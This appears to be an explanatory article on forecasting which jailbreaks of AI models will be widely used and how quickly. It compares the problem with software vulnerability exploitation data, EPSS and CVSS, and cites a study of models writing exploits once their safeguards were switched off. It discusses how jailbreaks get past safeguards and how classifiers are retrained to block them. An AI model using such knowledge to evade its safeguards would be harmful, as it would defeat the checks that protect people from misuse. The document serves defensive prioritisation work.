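# Forecasting which AI jailbreaks will be widely exploited, and how quickly

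## Jailbreaks, exploitation and what a forecast must say

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. People who want the answers anyway, and researchers who want to know whether the refusals hold, look for prompts that get past the safeguards and find many. A developer cannot study and fix all of them at once, so it has to guess which ones other people will use. Forecasting means making that guess explicit soon after someone finds a jailbreak, before the outcome is clear.

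### The reusable part and the request it carries

A typical jailbreak prompt combines text that defeats the safeguards with a harmful question or instruction. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the first part the exploit and the second the payload. The same exploit can work with different payloads, so someone with no particular skill can copy a working exploit from a website, add their own question and send it.

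A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines the term to include jailbreaks that work even across unrelated fields, whereas a non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who attacks models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Such a jailbreak consistently yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a complicated project needs, rather than one toxic reply.

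Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of a jailbreak dispute over its model Claude Fable 5, divides jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

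A jailbreak's universality matters to a forecaster because it affects whether other people would want to use it. Piet and colleagues argue that a single-purpose jailbreak will have fewer users because it costs more per use and doesn't help people with other purposes. They believe that most jailbreaks seen in real use so far have been universal, but their dataset can't test this because they built it from universal jailbreaks. They also left out attacks that a computer program generates by trial and optimisation, because they consider these less common in practice, expensive to run and dependent on expert knowledge. The jailbreaks in research papers may therefore be a poor sample of the ones people use.

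Knowing that a universal jailbreak exists tells a developer little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that its testers found one in every system they examined, although the expert time needed has risen for certain models. In one comparison from Davies, the team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Safeguards also still vary widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI reports putting four leading models through the same tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Safeguards that hold in one test can still fail against other attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak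 Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Two places to fix a jailbreak

Developers usually fix a particular jailbreak in one of two ways. They can train the model further so that it refuses the prompts it had been answering, or they can change a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Developers also use other layers of protection, such as limits on who gets access and later analysis of usage records.

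Developers can respond to new jailbreaks faster by retraining a classifier, which is a smaller system with one job, than by retraining a leading model, which is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. In their experiments, they retrained a classifier every week, using its own past classifications as labels. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without the retraining, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts.

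In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a jailbreak a developer needs to block similar attacks. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, carrying other harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input classifier on these imitations and harmless queries. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when someone uses a given jailbreak, fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. The models date from 2024, and the researchers fixed the altered versions in advance, so the test did not include attackers adapting to the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might design around it.

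On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The fix took under three weeks while the product was offline and the government was waiting, which is probably close to the most urgency a developer ever faces. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

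Running a classifier also adds to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. A later design reduced the increase to about 1%.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's position that repairing jailbreak vulnerabilities takes long-term work across disciplines rather than quick fixes. They dispute this, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The two positions are partly compatible, because a classifier can stop a known technique within days or weeks without fixing the underlying weakness in the model. Developers can rely on such quick fixes only when they run the service themselves. Davies points out that anyone who can download and alter a model can remove its guardrails altogether.

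### From discovery to mass use

Between one person finding a jailbreak and thousands using it lie several steps, and different people can see each of them.

| Stage | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a prompt that works | The finder, and the developer if its monitoring catches the attempts |
| Disclosure | Someone makes the jailbreak known, privately to the developer or to the public | The developer alone, or everyone |
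| Diffusion | The technique spreads from its finder to other people and platforms, often by reposting | Anyone, on open sites; only members, in closed groups |
| Weaponization | Someone turns the jailbreak into something that reliably carries out an attack | The attacker, and sometimes the developer or outside investigators |
| Mass use | Many unconnected people use the jailbreak or close variants of it | The developer, from its own traffic |

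The order is not fixed. A criminal can weaponize a jailbreak without disclosing it to anyone, and a prompt that works on the first attempt needs little weaponizing. Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 separately scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it then takes to turn it into a working attack. The CNAS briefing grades diffusion in steps, from a technique known to a single sophisticated team, through one shared among groups, to a prompt that anyone can copy from a public page.

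Outsiders can see little of how jailbreaks are disclosed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting them. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, that route is a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for findings and binds them to secrecy, in Anthropic's case even after a fix. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Reports to other developers may get no real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. Many finders post on the social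 network X instead. Researchers outside the companies can therefore count only the public posts, and they don't know what share of all disclosures these make up.

Those posts also give a skewed impression of how hard models are to jailbreak. Davies describes one model that took the team about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer's published safety results may cover biological misuse while a triumphant post on X covers one of the easier subjects, and both can be accurate.

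Forecasters most need to observe mass use, but it is the hardest outcome to observe from outside. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test of a detector would use real traffic from the companies that run the models, but that privacy restrictions rule this out, so they used public collections of prompts instead. Developers do study misuse of their own services. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who use AI, but the company chooses what to publish. For most jailbreaks, few people can compare reposting, which outsiders can track, with actual use, which the developer can track.

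Mass use is also narrower than exploitation in the wild, which covers any use against real targets or services by people other than testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. This is alarming and counts as exploitation in the wild, but use by one organisation is not mass use. The number of users measures how widely a jailbreak has spread but not how much harm each user can do.

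### What the forecast has to contain

A developer deciding which jailbreaks to fix first wants to forecast which ones will be widely used and how soon. Knowing which ones will spread helps the developer rank the fixes, but the ranking can change once the developer uses the timing forecast to judge whether each fix will arrive in time.

A forecast should state a checkable event, a probability and a date. Suppose a new jailbreak appears on a public forum on 1 March. One analyst writes that it is serious and could spread fast. No later event can prove this wrong, because "could" allows for every outcome and "fast" has no end date. A second analyst writes that there is a 30% probability that at least 1,000 unconnected accounts will have used the jailbreak, or a close variant, by 15 March. The developer can check this forecast in its records. The threshold of 1,000 is arbitrary, but the analyst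 has to fix it beforehand. One result will not settle whether 30% was the right number, but fifty forecasts at 30% will give a fair idea, since about fifteen of them should come true if the probability is right.

The date also helps the developer decide which jailbreak to address first. If a new classifier takes ten days to train and release, a jailbreak with a 30% chance of mass use by 15 March needs attention before one with the same chance by 1 June, other things being equal. The developer couldn't tell these two cases apart from the first analyst's warning.

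### Why being right 98% of the time can be useless

When an event has a low base rate, meaning that it happens in a small share of all cases, a forecast can be accurate but useless. If 2 in every 100 jailbreaks reached mass use (an invented figure), a rule that always answers "no" would be right 98% of the time, but it would miss both of the jailbreaks that the developer needed to hear about.

A forecasting rule can be useful even if it is less accurate overall than always answering "no". If 20 of 1,000 jailbreaks will spread, a rule that correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. Only about 16% of its 116 warnings are correct, and its overall accuracy is 90%, compared with 98% for always answering "no". Yet the developer can closely examine 116 jailbreaks instead of 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 that will spread.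 The rule should therefore be judged by how many of the spreading jailbreaks it catches and how much work it wastes on false alarms, rather than by its overall accuracy.

The base rate also depends on which jailbreaks are counted. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and fewer narrow harmful ones, and at the end of June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A forecaster who counts every minor finding will get a far lower rate of spread than one who counts only universal jailbreaks posted publicly, so the two figures would not be comparable.

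### The record of software flaws

Software security has faced a similar sorting problem for decades. Researchers report far more flaws than any organisation can repair at once, and attackers use only some of them, so defenders have to choose which to fix first. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports of flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and helped to time the public announcements.

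People working on jailbreaks have already begun to borrow from software security. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far software security's disclosure practices can help with AI safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in July 2026 in the practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, refers to the standard severity score for software flaws and discusses what two decades of scoring those flaws could teach people who score jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

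Severity is only part of what a forecaster needs, and software flaws have a public record of exploitation that jailbreaks lack. A public catalogue gives each known software flaw a number and a date, and other lists name the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Researchers can therefore measure how long exploitation took, calculate what share of flaws were exploited, and check predictions against what happened, including those of EPSS, a daily forecast of which software flaws will be exploited.

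## How soon software flaws are exploited after disclosure

Time-to-exploit is the time from a software flaw's disclosure or patch, the update that repairs it, to its first known exploitation. The two best-known records of it differ widely because the companies behind them start counting on different days, include different flaws and average them differently. Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for clients, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before the software's maker released a patch. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, gives a median of 80 days after publication for the first half of 2026.

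### What starts and stops each clock

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed exploitation. The result is negative for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's mean as 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. An earlier article, Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, gives 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023.

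Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. That is true of many flaws, but the mean can be negative even when others are exploited well after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch, two flaws 10 days after it and one flaw 50 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet anyone who installs patches within a week fixes three of the ten flaws before attackers exploit them. The mean can also fall because zero-days make up more of the sample, even if attackers exploit patched flaws no faster than before. In 2023, Mandiant saw both a larger share of zero-days and faster exploitation of patched flaws.

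VulnCheck measures the time from when a flaw's entry, called a CVE, appears in the public catalogue of software flaws to the earliest evidence of exploitation. At that point the flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV. The publication date stands in for when defenders usually learn of a flaw (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*). The median delay was 120 days for the KEVs of 2025. It fell to 80 days for the 495 KEVs of the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

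Which flaws a study includes probably matters more than which dates it uses. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered 138 exploited flaws, 97 of them zero-days. All were disclosed that year, so the analysis left out any older flaw that attackers first used in 2023. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared, so a flaw from 2015 that attackers first used in March 2026 enters the 2026 figures with a delay of about eleven years.

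The companies also see different attackers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its metrics on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks, and the three flaws its investigators encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days. VulnCheck gathers reports from many outside sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 of these sources were the first to report at least one KEV. A third of those KEVs were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, with a large share of them in WordPress plugins.

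Other samples give different results. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 severe flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that attackers took three days on average after disclosure, and that 71% of the exploitation began within a week. In CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), which uses attack data from customers' servers, 85% of 332 exploited flaws were attacked within 30 days of publication. VulnCheck's comparable share is 39%. For 2025, Rapid7 (2026) used a different endpoint, the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw to its own list of KEVs. The median time was 5.0 days, down from 8.5 a year earlier.

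Mandiant, VulnCheck, Rapid7 and CrowdSec all sell security products or services, and customers have more reason to buy if they believe that attackers are fast. This is a reason to look at the whole distribution behind a headline number, though it is not evidence that the counts are wrong.

### A fast group and a long tail

VulnCheck publishes enough detail to do this. The table groups its KEVs by the time from CVE publication to the first evidence of exploitation.

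| Time to first known exploitation | KEVs of 2025 | KEVs of January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| Within 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Attackers had exploited 116 of the flaws in the 2026 column by the day of publication, including two whose CVE entries were still unpublished. They exploited another 75 within a month of publication, or about 2.4 a day, and then about one every two days for the rest of the first year. They took more than a year to exploit another 148 flaws, including 55 that took more than four years.

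No single average describes these 495 flaws well. The median is 80 days, but few flaws were first exploited around then, between the early group and those exploited long after disclosure. The mean is far higher. It would be about 268 days even if the first 116 flaws were counted as zero and every other flaw were placed at the earliest edge of its band. A defender relying on either average would miss that almost a quarter of the flaws were already under attack on the first day.

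The table also shows that the share of KEVs exploited within a month barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%, while the median fell from 120 to 80 days. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly listed KEVs were more than a year old and more were between one month and one year old. VulnCheck reads the drop as a sign that flaws are becoming KEVs much faster overall, but a defender who needs to respond in the first few weeks faces about the same odds as before.

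OpenEMR is free software that medical practices use for patient records. In November 2026, more than 100 of its flaws received CVE entries. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies of the software as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the CVE assignments on 8 November. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, two of which dated from earlier in the year. VulnCheck observed no attacks on most of the new flaws. Attacks on a flaw may also first be seen years later. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an early Mandiant analysis, describes flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen using in 2019.

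The OpenEMR attacks came from only 12 internet addresses. Time-to-exploit is based on the first known use of a flaw, which may come from one group, so a developer who applied the same measure to jailbreaks would learn little about when mass use begins, which is the date they need. The gap between first use and mass use can be long. An older study by Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

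### How reliable the dates are

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, checked the exploitation dates behind several public catalogues, covering 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date available was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Another 875 had a first-hand observation, nearly always from a network of decoy machines.

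Catalogues often add flaws in bulk, and 1,041 of the dates fell on days of bulk listings or imports. CISA, for example, listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened. A flaw attackers had been using since 2018 could then appear to have gone unexploited for three years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that one data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which affected 40% of the dates in their first measurement.

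The study excluded the bulk listings and the pairs of dates that couldn't be put in order. Of the remaining flaws, 2,389 were exploited after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days. The middle half of these delays ranged from about 28 days to more than three and a half years. Another 69 flaws were exploited before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days. The study reports the two groups separately because a combined mean would mix two populations.

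Late listing can also exaggerate how much attackers have sped up. If a catalogue opens in 2021, the older flaws in it will have long recorded delays even if attackers exploited them quickly. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a count of 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the median time-to-exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021, about five for 2023 and zero for 2025. Some of this fall is probably real, since Mandiant's series shows the same trend. But part of it could come from late listing of older flaws and from missing data on recent ones, because nobody can yet have observed a three-year delay for a flaw disclosed in 2025.

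Garrity notes that not every flaw in VulnCheck's same-day group is a zero-day. Sometimes a flaw gets its CVE number late, perhaps because someone noticed the attacks, and the delay from CVE entry to exploitation is then recorded as zero even if a patch has existed for a long time. VulnCheck itself published the CVE entries for 34 of the 495 KEVs.

### The flaws that nobody exploits

All these records measure delay only among flaws that attackers did exploit. A defender can use them to estimate how soon exploitation tends to come if it comes, but not how likely it is. Rapid7's 71% is the share of exploited flaws whose exploitation began within a week. The chance that a newly published flaw will be exploited in its first week is far lower.

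How quickly flaws appear to be exploited also depends on how long analysts observe them. Suppose 1,000 flaws are published on the same day, and attackers exploit five within a month, five more within the year and four in later years. An analyst who checks after one month finds five exploited flaws and reports that 100% of exploitation happens within a month. Another who checks after ten years finds 14 and reports 36%. Both leave out the unexploited flaws. Counting all 1,000, the chance that a given flaw was exploited in its first month was 0.5% in both cases. A lab would make the same mistake if it timed only the jailbreaks that became popular and then assumed that every new one would become popular within days.

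VulnCheck gives a rough idea of how many flaws are ever exploited. It divides the KEVs added in a period by the CVEs published in the same period. The ratio was 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. This is not the probability that a new flaw will be exploited, because the two counts cover different sets of flaws. The 495 KEVs include 148 that were more than a year old, while many of the newly published CVEs have been public for only weeks, so attackers have had little time to exploit them.

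The ratio also depends on the number of CVEs. Compared with the previous six months, KEVs rose by 10% and CVEs by 45%, so the ratio fell even though attackers exploited more flaws. The KEV count includes only exploitation that someone noticed and reported. For instance, VulnCheck's catalogue includes the eight OpenEMR flaws, but CISA's included none of them when Baines wrote.

A proper estimate follows one group of flaws for a fixed time. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which describes an early version of the system for forecasting which flaws attackers will use, covered the 12 months after publication and included only flaws observed for that whole period. VulnCheck's numbers allow a cruder estimate over one month. Its ratio implies about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, and roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, became KEVs within 31 days. That count was in line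 with VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, despite the surge in published flaws. Attackers will eventually exploit a larger share, but nobody will know how much larger for years.

### The patch gap

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and the time between its release and its installation is called the patch gap. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis in which half of known exploited flaws remained unpatched after 87 days, compared with a median of 107 days for other flaws. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Defenders seem to patch about 20 days sooner when they know of attacks, but that is still much slower than attackers exploit the flaws in the fast group.

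Releasing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work back to the flaw. But when the developer of a hosted AI model updates a safeguard classifier on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once, and attackers get no copies of the two versions to compare. Most of the developer's delay therefore comes from making the fix, so a time-to-exploit figure is more useful to the developer if it starts at disclosure rather than at the patch date.

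### How AI shortens the step from patch to exploit

Working back from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could do this alone. An n-day is a flaw that is public and patched but still exploitable on machines without the patch. The researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and also tested Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time.

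The test used 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the source code change, the severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access and no example of an attack. To prove that it had found the right flaw, the model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 patches, the first after about 12 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 did it for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for only two.

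The models then had to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code changes before it ships the update containing them, and the median wait for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with the same model could have had an exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users had the fix.

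Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The researchers used 21 patches from January and February 2026 for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in computing charges. It also built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model built one. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Forecasts based on how hard an exploit is for a human expert can evidently go out of date when a model builds the exploit.

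The study measures only one step of an attack, writing the exploit, and does so under favourable conditions. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone rather than the full browser, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Their historical comparison may also make the old pace look too slow. They cite Mandiant's 2020 analysis, by Metrick and colleagues, as finding that 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. The percentages in that analysis imply roughly the reverse. Attackers first exploited 27% of 60 flaws within a month of the patch and 15% later, or about 16 within a month and nine after. Even so, going from weeks of expert work to hours and a few thousand dollars is a large change. And since the public models had their safeguards off, the results suggest what a person with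 an effective jailbreak might get from those models.

VulnCheck found few signs of AI in the exploitation record. Of 1,061 CVEs that researchers attribute to AI-assisted discovery, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation by the end of June 2026. VulnCheck considers this close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws and concludes that fears about AI-discovered flaws exceed the evidence. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% is the KEV-to-CVE ratio, which includes many old flaws, and because 14 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

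The finding is also consistent with Anthropic's. VulnCheck counted attacks on flaws that AI helped to find, regardless of who carried them out or what tools they used, while Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model could write exploits for flaws that were already public. Neither measured how often attackers use AI to write exploits. Rapid7 came closer to measuring this, finding that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

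If exploits become easier to develop, attacks will not necessarily rise to match, because attackers already ignore many flaws that others have shown how to exploit. Mandiant knew of no exploitation for 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had public exploit code or a public demonstration.

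## EPSS, a daily forecast of which software flaws will be exploited

As Mandiant's figure shows, public exploit code is a weak guide on its own, so a forecaster has to combine it with other signs. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does this for every published CVE. *What is EPSS?*, from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), describes it as a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of exploitation in the wild within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day for free.

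### From records of attacks to a daily score

EPSS forecasts whether an attempt to exploit a flaw will be recorded. Its third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), counts an attempt even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the sensors behind EPSS will record at least one attempt in the next 30 days. One attempt counts as much as a million, so a high score is not a forecast of mass use. The score also doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or how well a particular organisation protects its machines.

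The third version of EPSS learned from attacks recorded by four organisations, whose sensors include decoy machines and systems that scan network traffic for known attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded 6.4 million observations, each consisting of a flaw and a day on which someone tried to exploit it. The observations covered 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then. Most of the sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a detection rule. They also cover internet-facing computers better than cars or industrial equipment, so attackers may be exploiting some flaws that have no recorded attempts.

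The model is then trained to find what the attacked flaws had in common, using 1,477 inputs per flaw, most of them yes-or-no facts. Jacobs and colleagues included the flaw's age because they expected old flaws to attract fewer attackers, as fewer machines still have them. The software's vendor is a proxy for how widely the product is used. The model also uses phrases from the flaw's written description, such as "remote attacker" and "code execution". Other inputs record whether exploit code is available on any of three public sites and how many Twitter posts mentioned the flaw in the past 7, 30 and 90 days.

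Training determines how much weight each of these inputs gets. The model consists of many decision trees, each a series of questions about the flaw, and training adds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. An input can therefore matter more in some combinations than in others. Public exploit code, for instance, might raise the probability a lot for a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet and very little for one that requires physical access. Public exploit code was the most influential group of inputs, and the number of references in the CVE entry was the most influential single input.

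Each day, a program gathers the latest inputs for every CVE and runs them through the trained model. If someone publishes exploit code for a flaw on Tuesday, its score can rise on Wednesday. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count over 360 days in which an average of 677 flaws changed score each day. Rises were more than three times as common as falls.

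The model is retrained on new attack records much less often. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of at least two model updates a year. But every daily file that Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) collected for *Ties at the Top* between March 2025 and April 2026 has the same model identifier.

### How CVSS scores severity

Many organisations still decide what to fix with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score that most people see, the Base score, has two parts. For a flaw whose damage stays within the affected component, Hellsten and colleagues give the version 3 formulas as:

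Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The first four terms are numerical weights for how an attacker reaches the flaw (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The other three measure the loss of confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can alter it) and availability (whether they can make the system unusable). The Base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded to one decimal place and capped at 10.

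A flaw gets a Base score of 9.8 if it is easy to exploit over the internet, needs no account and no action by the victim, and causes the highest loss on all three counts. The two parts of the score are about 3.9 and 5.9. The total is the same whether the flaw is in software that millions of people use or in an abandoned program that no attacker cares about, and it does not change when someone publishes exploit code.

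### Coverage, efficiency and effort

EPSS and CVSS use different scales, so the fair way to compare them is to turn each into a rule for choosing flaws to repair and see which exploited flaws it flags. Suppose attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 flaws in a month. A rule flags 50 flaws for repair, including 12 of the 20 exploited ones.

- Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule flags: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
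- Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit: 12 of 50, or 24%.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.

Machine-learning researchers call efficiency "precision" and coverage "recall". Choosing 50 flaws at random would catch one exploited flaw on average, so this rule catches 12 times as many as chance would. The looser rule in the earlier jailbreak example, with 18 correct warnings out of 116, had 90% coverage but only about 16% efficiency. Applied here, it would catch six more exploited flaws but require 66 more repairs, or 11 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a repair costs and how much harm an attack would do.

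Jacobs and colleagues trained the third version of EPSS on data up to the end of October 2022. They scored all flaws as they stood on 1 December and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts recorded over the next 30 days. The table shows how well several rules performed.

| Rule for choosing flaws | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
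| Highest EPSS scores, up to a fixed effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Description mentions code execution | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| Metasploit, a public attack toolkit, has an exploit for it | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| CISA lists it as a KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

The two rows at about 15% effort are the most useful comparison, because companies fix about that share of their open flaws in a month. For the same number of repairs, EPSS covered 90% of the attacked flaws and CVSS about a third. The last row shows CISA's list, which includes only flaws that attackers have already used. Barely half of them had a recorded exploitation attempt that month, so a flaw exploited in the past may not be exploited again in the next 30 days.

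The probabilities also need to be about the right size to be useful. The study reports a Brier score of 0.0162. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if an attempt occurred and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. About 4% of flaws drew attempts that month, so giving every flaw a 4% probability would have scored about 0.039. EPSS's score was less than half of that, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than a score so close to zero might imply.

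### The current version

FIRST began publishing EPSS version 5 scores on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a performance score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4, both on the same data from May 2026. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. Version 5 covers more than 318,000 CVEs.

| Version | First scores | Main features | Performance score and test date |
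|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 inputs; forecast for the first year after publication | 0.300, December 2022 |
| 2 | 2022 | 1,164 inputs; forecast for the next 30 days | 0.429, December 2022 |
| 3 | 2023 | 1,477 inputs; more sources of attack data | 0.780, December 2022 |
| 4 | March 2025 | Adds malware activity and mentions on websites | 0.514, May 2026 |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code; recalibrated probabilities | 0.633, May 2026 |

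The 2022 scores measure the area under the curve that plots efficiency against coverage, and the 2026 scores appear to use the same measure. But the tests used different flaws and different attack records, so version 5 is not necessarily worse than version 3. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same data.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares using EPSS version 4 with fixing every flaw that has a CVSS score of 7 or more. The CVSS rule meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws, and only about 6% of those drew an exploitation attempt in the next 30 days. Using EPSS covered roughly the same share of the flaws that drew attempts, but it meant fixing only 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those drew an attempt.

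These measurements come from Empirical Security, which has a commercial interest in EPSS. According to its *EPSS Models*, the company generates the scores that FIRST publishes, and it sells customers a version with hourly updates. FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or code, partly because the companies that supply the attack records asked it not to. Outsiders can still compare the archived daily scores with later events.

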